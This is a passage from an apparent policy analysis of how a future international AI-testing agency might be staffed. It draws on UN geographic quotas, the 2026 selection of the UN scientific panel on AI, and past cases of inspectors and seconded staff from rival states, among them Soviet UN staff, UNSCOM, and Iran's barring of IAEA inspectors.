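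Extrapolating the Carnegie count to all authors gives perhaps 100 Indian-educated conference authors who still work in India. If an agency with 300 posts filled India's five or so entirely from this group, India would lose about a twentieth of the group. Recruiting from the far larger group of Indians abroad would remove none of them. No comparable figure exists for most African countries, where losing even two or three people could close a university's only AI group.

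Whether a country gains in the end depends on how many people return. Suppose that an expert would have worked at home for another 25 years, but instead spends five at the agency and returns with probability *r*. If the experience makes her *m* times as useful each year, the country breaks even when

20 × *r* × *m* = 25, or *m* = 1.25 ÷ *r*

If everyone returns, each must be 25 per cent more useful than before. If 80 per cent return, the figure is 56 per cent, and if only half do, each must be two and a half times as useful. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because people who stay abroad may send money home or help former colleagues, and some would have emigrated anyway. For someone who has already left, any return is a gain. Assessing the effect requires data on where former staff work five or ten years later. The UN publishes how many staff leave, but figures on where they go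 next are hard to find.

More is known about who gets trained. Associate experts are young professionals whose governments pay for them to work at the UN. Over ten years the Secretariat had 2,612 of them, and 966 later became staff. According to the UN's advisory committee on budgets, 87.9 per cent of those 966 came from developed countries, because those countries pay for most of the places. Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands also sponsored nationals of other states. Only 3.3 per cent of the 966 went into geographical posts, so the statistics on desirable ranges barely reflect developed countries' advantage.

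Internships have a similar problem. The Group of 77 pointed out in February 2025 that 175,781 people had applied for 2,765 UN internships in two years, and that young people from its member countries often cannot afford to take an internship. If an AI agency relied on unpaid or government-funded trainees, it would train mostly people who already had other ways to learn.

### Who would get the posts

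"The Global South" includes countries with very different chances of filling technical posts. If an agency's technical staff had taken their first degrees in the same countries, and in the same proportions, as in the Carnegie data, 61 per cent of them would come from China and India. The agency could then report that 61 per cent of its technical core came from the Global South even if the core included no Africans or Latin Americans.

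According to UN figures, China accounted for about 62 per cent of the Secretariat's shortfall at the end of 2024, excluding Japan and the United States. Recruiting to the desirable ranges would therefore do much more for China than for small, poor states. China makes the demand both on its own and with the Group. Its representative told the Fifth Committee in March 2023 that China was "seriously concerned" about geographical representation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

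Defenders of a common Southern claim can reply that the Group has more bargaining power with China than without it, and that a less Western staff may seem more impartial to everyone in the Group. This reply gives some support to the claim about acceptability, but it doesn't address the needs of a country that wants its own officials trained or its own languages included in a test. An agency that publishes one figure for all developing countries should therefore also publish a figure that excludes China and India.

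### Rank and posts that stay with one country

Two countries with equal numbers of staff can have very different influence. A diplomat told Badache that his country had 23 nationals in the Secretariat, within its range of 20 to 30, but nobody above the middle professional grades in New York. Totals that include support staff can be even more misleading. In the figures Badache examined, Afghans made up 3.1 per cent of all Secretariat staff and Albanians 0.08 per cent, but Albania had 20 people in professional posts and Afghanistan had 18.

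Governments seem to pay most attention to senior posts. Most of the diplomats Badache interviewed did not know how many of their nationals worked in the Secretariat, but they knew exactly how many were under-secretaries-general or assistant secretaries-general, the two ranks just below the Deputy Secretary-General. The Group of 77 likewise asks for more posts at director level and above. If senior posts do the most to make an agency acceptable, filling a quota with junior staff would shrink the pool of candidates for many jobs and add little legitimacy.

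Some senior UN posts have stayed with one country for decades. In October 2024 the Secretary-General chose Tom Fletcher to lead the UN's humanitarian office, making him the sixth Briton in a row to do so. Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* also lists peacekeeping, which France has traditionally led, and political affairs, which has gone to Americans. The practice is not limited to the West, as all four heads of the Department of Economic and Social Affairs since 2007 have been Chinese. Fletcher was chosen weeks after member states adopted the Pact for the Future, in which they repeated that no state or group of states should have a monopoly on senior posts.

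Merit alone probably does not explain why six Britons in a row have held the humanitarian coordination post. If the best candidate were British a third of the time and each appointment were independent, the chance of six in a row would be one in 729. Appointments are not fully independent, but many countries have people skilled in humanitarian coordination.

The overall distribution is harder to judge because the answer depends on the measure. The five permanent members of the Security Council make up less than 3 per cent of the membership but received more than 20 per cent of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022. That share is not excessive by population or money, since China, the United States and Britain alone have about 22 per cent of the world's people, and China and the United States now pay 42 per cent of the regular budget. The figure is more striking for Western Europe and its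 associated states, which make up 15 per cent of the members and received around 48 per cent of the appointments.

In an AI agency, the posts to watch would be those whose holders decide which models to test, what counts as a dangerous result and whether to publish it. An American might well be the best first head of model evaluation, which would justify that appointment but not a custom of reserving the post for Americans. China would probably ask for a post of equal importance, perhaps in verification, and the two countries could divide the technical leadership between them while staff numbers stayed within the desirable ranges.

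Staff assignments matter as well as grades. Clark found evidence that managers at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) send staff with privileged nationalities and professional backgrounds to deal with economically powerful countries. An AI agency could likewise hire many Africans and Latin Americans but put them all in training programmes, while Americans and Europeans inspected the leading laboratories. A useful staffing report would therefore show nationality by function and grade. Job cuts need the same scrutiny. When the UN was planning its cuts for 2026, the African Group asked it to disclose the nationality and region of staff in the affected posts, especially the posts it proposed to abolish.

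### Votes, access and money

A government with limited bargaining power may have to choose between seeking posts and seeking other things, such as votes. In *Developing Country Representation and Public Attitudes Toward International Organizations*, McDowell and Gueorguiev used survey experiments in Argentina, China, South Africa and Turkey to study decision-making at the IMF. Respondents were more supportive of taking part in the IMF when developing countries had a greater say in it. Changing the voting rules may therefore win public support without changing the staff, though no experiment has directly compared the two approaches.

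Access to AI may matter more to the Global South than posts at the agency. At the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, the Group of 77 (2025) complained that the benefits of AI and access to it "remain highly uneven". Hiring one more Malawian at headquarters would not give Malawi's universities any computing power. Chan and colleagues similarly criticise AI companies, arguing that including more people from poor countries changes little if control and profits stay where they were. Emerging powers have also had mixed success in winning posts, and Parízek and Stephen, in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, describe how they are seeking other ways to reach their goals.

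Posts still offer influence over what the agency examines, which votes and computing power do not. Staff draft the test plans and reports before delegates see them, and a delegation has difficulty voting on a risk that nobody has examined. But this applies mainly to posts with some control over the agenda. A poor country would probably gain more from a year's computing time for a national testing laboratory than from a junior administrative post, though it might reasonably give up the computing time for the post of head of test planning.

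## How the UN chose its 40-member scientific panel on AI

The UN has already divided places on an AI body among countries once, when it chose the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The members are unpaid, part-time experts, not staff, and most have other jobs at universities, companies or research institutes. They review existing research and do not test models, set rules or inspect anyone. But their selection is the closest real test of geographic balance in AI, because the UN had few places to fill, governments wanted both expertise and a broad membership, and much of the expertise was in two countries.

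### A limit of two members per country

The General Assembly set the criteria in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. It asked the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people on the basis of "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He also had to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members could have the same nationality or the same affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible. The members would elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

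These criteria give geography more weight than Article 101 of the Charter does. The resolution lists expertise and balance side by side and calls neither paramount. The limit of two per nationality is also a hard quota that applies however good a country's third candidate is. It prevents one country from dominating, but the resolution reserves no seats for any country or region.

The nationality limit nearly disappeared during the negotiations. A United Nations (2025) draft of 24 June allowed at most two members of the same nationality and did not mention affiliation. In a United Nations (2025) draft of 17 July, the limit applied only to affiliation, so the Secretary-General could have recommended ten Americans from five universities, subject to the general requirement of balance. The final text has both limits. It does not specify which nationality counts for a dual national, which a staffing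 rule for an agency would have to do.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English, and covered subjects from machine learning and AI security to climate science, ethics and international law. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. For comparison, the UN Secretariat receives about 175 applications for each geographical vacancy.

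ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, reviewers first assessed everyone for expertise, and the UN then chose 40 people using all the criteria, including geography. That resembles the reading of Article 101 in which competence is a threshold. The FAQ does not give the threshold, the number of applicants who passed it or their nationalities.

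Soon after the Assembly adopted the resolution, Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* warned that the nationality and affiliation limits might exclude "world-class talent". The bell-curve model used earlier for recruitment can give a rough estimate of how much the nationality limit could have lowered the panel's average skill. If the UN had taken the best 40 of 2,600 applicants, their average skill would have been about 2.5 standard deviations above that of all applicants. If three quarters of the applicants were American or Chinese, roughly those countries' share of authors at the NeurIPS conference, the UN could have taken only four of them and would have had to choose the other 36 from the remaining 650 applicants. The average would then have fallen to about 2.1. If every country had instead sent the same number of equally able applicants,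 the limit would have made almost no difference.

The true loss was probably smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, because the panel also needed economists, lawyers and specialists in health and education, who are less concentrated in two countries than machine-learning researchers. The calculation also measures skill on a single scale, but there is no obvious way to rank a philosopher against a roboticist.

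### Who the members are

Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of 34 other countries. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The table compares the number of members from each UN regional group with the number it would have if the UN had allocated seats in proportion to each group's member states. It counts the United States with Western Europe.

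| UN regional group | Members | Share of panel | Seats in proportion to number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 11.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 11.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 4.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 6.8 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 6.0 |

The Western group has two and a half times the share of seats that its number of states would give it, and every other group has less than its share. An African government could therefore call the panel unbalanced, and the US government could point out that it has only as many seats as Germany.

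The United States and China, the two leading AI states, each have two of the panel's 40 seats, or 5 per cent. If the UN had distributed the seats in proportion to where NeurIPS authors work, about 14 members would have been American and 16 Chinese. If it had used the country where they earned their first degree, the figures would have been about 5 and 23. The UN's ordinary staffing formula, which sets "desirable ranges" for each country, would give each of the two about five seats, so the panel's limit was much stricter towards them.

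A low limit per country also stops China and India from taking most of the places that go to developing countries, which leaves more for the smaller ones. Of the 20 members from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, or Asia outside Japan and South Korea, 17 come from countries other than China and India.

The panel is more American when members are counted by workplace instead of nationality. At least seven members work at institutions in the United States, but only two of them, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are listed as Americans. The other five are listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Italy. Six more members have posts with American organisations, bringing the total to at least 13 of the 40: Maria Ressa of the Philippines is a professor at Columbia University; Tuka Alhanai leads research at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi; Bilal Mateen is chief AI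 officer at PATH, a health organisation based in Seattle; Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind in Paris; and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. None of the biographies mentions a foreign national working at a Chinese institution.

Emigration affects the African seats most. Four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America, in Zurich, Luxembourg, Canada and Princeton. They may still have close ties with their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But not all eight members have the daily experience of African institutions that a government might have expected.

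Few members appear to have worked on frontier systems recently. Only Barral's and Nickel's biographies mention a current job at a company that trains frontier models, and Barral's field is imaging, robotics and health care. No biography mentions a post at OpenAI, Anthropic or a government institute that tests models. The biographies are only a sentence or two long, so they must omit some relevant experience. Several other members have built large systems, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, and Leslie Teo, who leads work on a language model for Southeast Asia. The panel also includes a philosopher, an economist, a physician and a journalist. This mix is reasonable for a report on AI's effects on society, but an agency could not staff a model-testing team this way.

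### The vote of 12 February 2026

No government asked for a vote on the resolution that created the panel, but the United States requested one on the appointment of its members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reports that the United States also would not give authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced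 by authoritarian regimes", and that it was concerned about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members.

None of these reported objections was about the number of Americans on the panel. Washington would still have considered a panel with 14 American members outside the UN's mandate. Giving the leading AI states more places might therefore make a body more competent without winning their support.

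Fears of authoritarian influence over the panel are hard to assess from members' nationalities alone. The panel has two Chinese members, one Russian and one Iranian, but the Iranian, Hoda Heidari, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. A government worried about outside pressure would learn more from a member's employer, funding and family circumstances than from their nationality.

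Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, saying that he had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov's biography describes a narrower role at the bank, Sberbank, as managing director for human-centric AI. It also says that he chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, so the concern about his links does not depend on his seniority at the bank. Ukraine could not vote against him alone because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine still supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it.

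Supporters responded mainly by defending the idea of the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said that AI governance had to guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries". Spain argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Mexico praised the diligence of the selection and the "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives. None of these statements addressed the complaint about transparency, which the UN could have answered by publishing the selection scores and the applicants' nationalities. Britain asked the members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, and to make those procedures public.

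Members have duties similar to those of staff under Article 100. As UN "experts on mission", they have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The resolution also requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, as candidates and during their term, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

### The first report and its critics

The panel first met on 3 March and released its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half".

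The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. An agency that looked for model testers only outside the United States and China might therefore not find them even in Europe.

The report makes no recommendations, as the panel's mandate requires. When a journalist asked why the report did not address whether an international body should examine models before release, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" (both answers are in the United Nations transcript of the briefing). An agency with power to approve or restrict models could not avoid political decisions in this way, so its members might find it much harder to agree.

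Ressa also said that "the hardest part was not the differences between nations". By her account, the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and what remained was "the minimum we all agree on". As co-chair, she was describing her own panel, but her account suggests that a mixed membership can agree on a text quickly, though perhaps only on a cautious one. That caution is not evidence against geographic balance, because a consensus rule would have the same effect on 40 experts from one country if they disagreed enough.

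A week after the report's release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel's methods in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but they argued that the report presents a "smoothed broad consensus" and does not explain how members settled disputes. They also argued that the report relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about AI capabilities, despite warning that developers often assess their own systems. They questioned why frontier AI and catastrophic risk receive more attention than harms from existing systems, and noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

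These criticisms concern method and independence, and do not show that particular findings are wrong. The critics also do not attribute the weaknesses to choosing members from 37 countries. A deadline of a few months could explain some of them. But if a few prominent members did set the priorities, a broad membership was not enough to spread influence over the text, and a staffing table that counted one person per country would not have revealed the problem.

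The panel's funding raises a separate question about its independence. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported the panel. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report doesn't state the amounts or any conditions, and doesn't include declarations of members' individual interests. Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The nationality limit cannot address such ties, and the affiliation limit would apply only if two members with the same funder counted as sharing an affiliation.

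### Larger panels and separate authors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reduces the conflict between expertise and geography by choosing many more people than the UN's AI panel. In August 2025 it announced 664 experts from 111 countries for its seventh assessment, an average of six per country, compared with barely more than one on the AI panel. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the scientists who lead the IPCC's working groups select from them with geography in mind, but without a fixed limit per nationality. The IPCC can therefore take dozens of authors from countries with many climate scientists and still include one from a country with few. On a 40-member panel, a second or third expert from a leading country takes a seat that could have gone to a country with no member.

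A report with hundreds of authors, like the IPCC's, takes years to write, and AI changes too fast for that. Governments also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them influence over the text. Bengio cited political wrangling over that summary as a reason to keep the AI panel's science separate from policy.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, separates national representation from authorship. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the report's advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. They advise the chair, who is responsible for the text, and specialist writers draft it. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributors, including the advisers. This arrangement lets a country have a representative without taking a place from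 a qualified author. But 30 countries are less than a sixth of the UN's membership, and an adviser may have little influence over the text.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar division for the UN. A committee of experts would draft the annual report and an advisory council would review it, an arrangement the proposal presented as a way to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The Assembly instead gave both jobs to one group of 40. This makes members from smaller countries full authors, with more influence than advisers would have, but every seat must then be filled with both expertise and representation in mind.

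The panel relied partly on permanent staff to produce its text. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies including ITU and UNESCO. The drafters reported to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The limit of two people per nationality did not apply to any of these people.

### What the panel shows about a permanent staff

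The selection shows that the UN can find 40 accomplished people from 37 countries for an AI body, and that most governments that voted would accept them, but not that the UN could hire such people full time. Silvio Savarese can sit on the panel while remaining Salesforce's chief scientist and a Stanford professor. To join an agency's staff, he would probably have to give up both jobs, and an inspector who kept a post at one AI company could not credibly examine its competitors.

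An agency with 100 posts in its technical core and a limit of two staff per nationality would need people from at least 50 countries, all with hands-on skill in frontier AI. The panel needed fewer countries and could accept experts in fields such as child development or space physics, so its 2,600 applicants are a poor guide to how many people could fill the agency's technical core.

The panel provides almost no evidence about secrecy. Its work covers only non-military AI and draws on existing research, so the UN never had to decide whether a Russian or Chinese member could see an unreleased American model, or whether an American member could see a Chinese one. Ukraine objected to a Russian expert even though the panel only reviews research. Governments would have much stronger reasons to object to an inspector from a rival country who could learn how their models work or where their data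 centres are vulnerable.

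## Deciding what staff from rival powers may see and do

An agency that tested and inspected frontier AI would hold several kinds of secret, and some leaks would do more lasting damage than others. Losing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be the worst. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. An employee can carry training methods out in memory, where no search will find them, but the methods lose value as other laboratories work them out. A list of security flaws stops being useful to a thief once the laboratory repairs them, and an inspection plan stops being useful to a cheating state once the inspection is over.

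Staff can also do harm without leaking anything, for example by softening a finding at their government's request. Article 100 forbids such instructions, but a government still has influence over people who depend on it for their next job or whose families live under its laws.

The opposite danger is that the agency will suspect honest staff. Americans and Chinese make up about three quarters of the researchers in the conference counts, so an agency that kept both groups away from sensitive work could lose most of its technical skill without catching any spies.

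### American loyalty checks from 1953

In the early 1950s, the US government suspected some of its own citizens at the UN of being Communists. According to the State Department's *Circular airgram*, the Secretary-General had believed that he could not dismiss staff for that reason. A commission of jurists then advised him not to employ any American if he had reasonable grounds to think that person was engaged, or likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States. It also advised Washington to give him the information he needed to decide.

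President Truman set up the procedure in January 1953. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) gives the text with later amendments. The Secretary-General sends the State Department the name of every American employee or candidate. For minor jobs of up to six months, the department searches its own files. For the rest, a federal personnel office also searches the files of the FBI and other agencies. If the search turns up damaging information about someone, the FBI investigates that person. A loyalty board of at least three officials, added in June 1953, then considers the case. The employee may answer the allegations in writing, bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The board sends its opinion to the Secretary-General, who makes the decision.

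These are real protections, but the board could rely on confidential evidence that the employee never saw. It had to decide whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government. That is the wrong test for an international employer, which needs to know whether someone will be loyal to the organisation. An American willing to pass UN papers to Washington could easily have met it.

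The checks also subjected Americans to suspicion that their colleagues did not face. In 1953 the UN's Administrative Tribunal awarded compensation to eleven Americans whom the Secretary-General had dismissed after they refused to answer questions from US investigators. The International Court of Justice advised the following year that the General Assembly had to honour the awards. In 1984 a US appeals court held in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* that the loyalty test, by then in use for three decades, violated the free speech rights of a doctor who had applied to the World Health Organization.

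### Soviet staff on loan from their government

The Soviet Union had much closer control over its nationals at the UN. It seconded them, meaning that it lent them for a fixed term. *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report prepared by US intelligence agencies, counted 773 Soviet staff in UN organisations in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself, 69 at the IAEA and 20 at ICAO. According to the report, Soviet ministries nominated the candidates, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them, and the Soviet mission in each host city supervised their UN work and wrote their appraisals.

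The employees also had to hand over their UN salaries. The mission then paid them what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent, and in some cases a housing allowance. The committee estimated that Moscow gained about $20 million a year, or roughly $26,000 per employee. Even if nobody asks them for secrets, employees cannot easily be independent when one government determines their pay, their appraisal and their next job.

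The committee's best-known estimate was that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985) put this at 200 out of 800 people, a total that covers all the UN organisations. A quarter of the Soviets at the UN itself would be about 117. The published text does not show how the intelligence agencies reached the estimate, and those agencies were direct opponents of the services they were describing. Even by their estimate, three in four of the Soviets were not intelligence officers, although the committee maintained that all of them had to help the KGB when asked.

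Geographical distribution helped create this system. In 1957 the General Assembly, wanting more staff from new and underrepresented members, recommended more fixed-term contracts for officials on loan from governments. The committee also alleged that Moscow sometimes stayed underrepresented on purpose, because this strengthened its claim to the posts it wanted most. Desirable ranges encourage this tactic because they count all posts equally. In an AI agency, a government a few posts short of its lower limit could turn down jobs in training and hold out for one in inspection planning.

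Washington responded by restricting staff by nationality. Senator William Roth proposed that Soviet UN staff should face the same travel limits inside the United States as Soviet diplomats. The Los Angeles Times reported that the UN would regard this as a breach of a 1947 agreement, but Congress passed the measure anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*, which argues for still tighter curbs, describes the measure as covering Secretariat officials from the Soviet Union, its allies and some other countries, such as Libya. A host government can therefore restrict an organisation's staff by nationality even if the organisation's own rules require equal treatment. This is a reason for an AI agency to be careful about putting its headquarters in a leading AI state.

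### The Yakimetz case

Secondment also raises the question of what happens when an employee breaks with the government that lent him. The Soviet national Vladimir Yakimetz worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977 on a five-year contract, according to the International Court of Justice's *Reading of the Advisory Opinion* (1987). He began as a reviser in the Russian translation service and later became a programme officer. The UN extended his contract to December 1983 on the basis that he was on secondment from the Soviet government.

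On 8 February 1983 Yakimetz's department head told him that he planned to request another extension of Yakimetz's contract. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet government positions. In November the UN told him that it would not extend his contract. He pointed to a General Assembly resolution under which staff with five years of good service should get "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent career.

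According to the case summary in United Nations (1987), the UN needed Soviet consent to renew Yakimetz's secondment but could have given him a career appointment without asking anyone, and the Secretary-General's lawyers accepted this. Yet the New York Times had quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that Soviet consent to an extension was essential and that "the Soviets refused". Yakimetz argued that the UN had never properly considered him because it wrongly believed it could not keep him without Soviet consent.

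The UN's Administrative Tribunal rejected his claim, and in 1987 the Court found by 11 votes to 3 that the Tribunal had made no error of law concerning the Charter. The Court did not rule that the UN had been right to let him go. It said the Tribunal could have treated the officials' statements as evidence that the missing consent had influenced the decision more than the Secretary-General admitted. But the Tribunal had not done so, and the Court would not substitute its own view.

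The Tribunal had also referred to a "widely held belief" that staff who break ties with their home countries no longer qualify for UN employment. The Court traced this to remarks by some delegates in 1953 and noted that the Assembly had never adopted it. If it were a rule, a country's share of posts would go only to people in good standing with its government, and dissidents and refugees would not count toward any country's share.

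A new AI agency would probably have to borrow testers from national institutes, since few other people have the experience. Each institute could then decide whether its testers stayed. The agency could reduce that power by offering good testers a direct contract after a year or two, but only if it was willing to annoy the institutes that lent them.

### Inspectors in Iraq

The most damaging case for inspectors involved the United States. In 1991 the Security Council created UNSCOM, a special commission, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM needed rare skills quickly, so it relied heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors to leave. UNSCOM withdrew almost everyone else too, so that Iraq could not choose inspectors by nationality. The whole team returned about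 a week later.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to collect information on the Iraqi military for its own purposes. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. Iraq had made the same accusation for years, partly to discredit inspections that were finding real violations, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss.

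In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors held UN contracts and were paid from Iraqi oil revenue instead of by their governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return. An AI agency would need the same rule, because governments would often know more than the agency about a hidden data centre and might expect to be told what its inspectors found there.

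### How states accept and refuse inspectors

UNSCOM worked under orders from the Security Council, but in ordinary treaty inspections the inspected state has a say over each inspector. Under the standard IAEA safeguards agreement, the Director General sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state may still object at any time after the Director General designates the inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. States that have adopted the stricter Additional Protocol have three months to reject an inspector, and silence counts as consent.

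Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each member state a list of inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks. Here too, the state accepts everyone on the list unless it objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging it. It can still object to an inspector it has already accepted, but that objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has given notice of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General takes the problem to the 41-state Executive Council.

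The protection against last-minute objections matters most, because without it a state with something to hide could wait to see who was coming and reject the one person able to find it. Neither treaty requires a state to prove that an inspector has done anything wrong before rejecting them. Both address whether enough inspectors remain, but neither protects a particular skill.

### Iran's removal of inspectors in 2023

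On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, after removing another shortly before. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this.

The IAEA would not say how many inspectors Iran had barred. VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023), a Reuters report, cites a diplomat who said that Iran had barred eight people, all of them French or German, and that only one expert in uranium enrichment remained on the team. If those eight and the inspector removed earlier made up a third of the core group, it had about 27 members. More than 100 inspectors were assigned to Iran, so it had removed less than a tenth of them but a third of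 the most experienced.

The IAEA's right to propose replacements was of little use because there were hardly any qualified people to propose. A senior diplomat told Reuters that probably fewer than five other enrichment experts had the necessary skills and were available, and that countries with such experts do not like to release them. The inspectors had also spent years getting to know the sites. An AI agency might well be in the same position, with many inspectors on its list but only a few who could tell from a cluster's records what it was training.

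Iran gave the inspectors' nationality as its reason for refusing them. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, reportedly said that they came from three European countries that "regularly demonstrated harsh political behaviors", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). The diplomats mentioned only two countries, and one diplomat told Dawn (2023) that the team already had no American or British members. Grossi called the link between governments' statements and their nationals' jobs "extreme and unjustified", and a statement on the German Federal Foreign Office's website called it unacceptable. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* points out that states may refuse inspectors, so the objection was to how Iran had used that right.

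Judging by the first inspector Iran removed, nationality seems a poor guide to how strict someone will be. Diplomats said he was Russian, and Russia was on much better terms with Iran than France or Germany was. Yet in January 2023 he had noticed that Iran had changed a group of centrifuges without telling the IAEA. The change had briefly raised enrichment to 83.7 per cent, close to weapons grade.

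The formal remedies did not bring the inspectors back. In October 2023 Grossi wrote to Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, wording that allows the matter to be referred to the Board. Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights, but that he was "exploring possibilities". In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the decision, and that month Eslami told Grossi that the position was "unchanged", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

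In September 2025 the IAEA still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025), but none of them was working there. The IAEA had withdrawn them all for their safety after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation. In the period covered by the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant. Because of the war, it is impossible to measure how much the loss of the experienced inspectors alone would have weakened verification. Grossi called that loss "a very serious blow", but nobody has published an example of anything the remaining team missed.

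A treaty on AI could limit how many inspectors a state may refuse in each field as well as in total. For example, it could let each state refuse up to a tenth of all inspectors but no more than a fifth of the specialists in any one field. Iran's nine removals would probably have met the first limit, since more than 100 inspectors were designated for Iran, but would have broken the second.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

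Argentina and Brazil took the opposite approach. In 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes, they created a joint agency, ABACC, which relies on inspectors from each country to check the other's sites. Most inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions and work for ABACC when it calls on them. The two countries have equal numbers of senior staff, and the top post alternates between them.

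Under UN rules, an inspector's nationality should make no difference to her work. But in ABACC, the joint nuclear inspection agency of Argentina and Brazil, her nationality makes her credible, because the Argentine government has good reason to believe an Argentine who says that a Brazilian plant is in order. Other countries might worry that the two neighbours would agree to overlook each other's violations, so the IAEA also inspects both, under an agreement that the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed in 1991.

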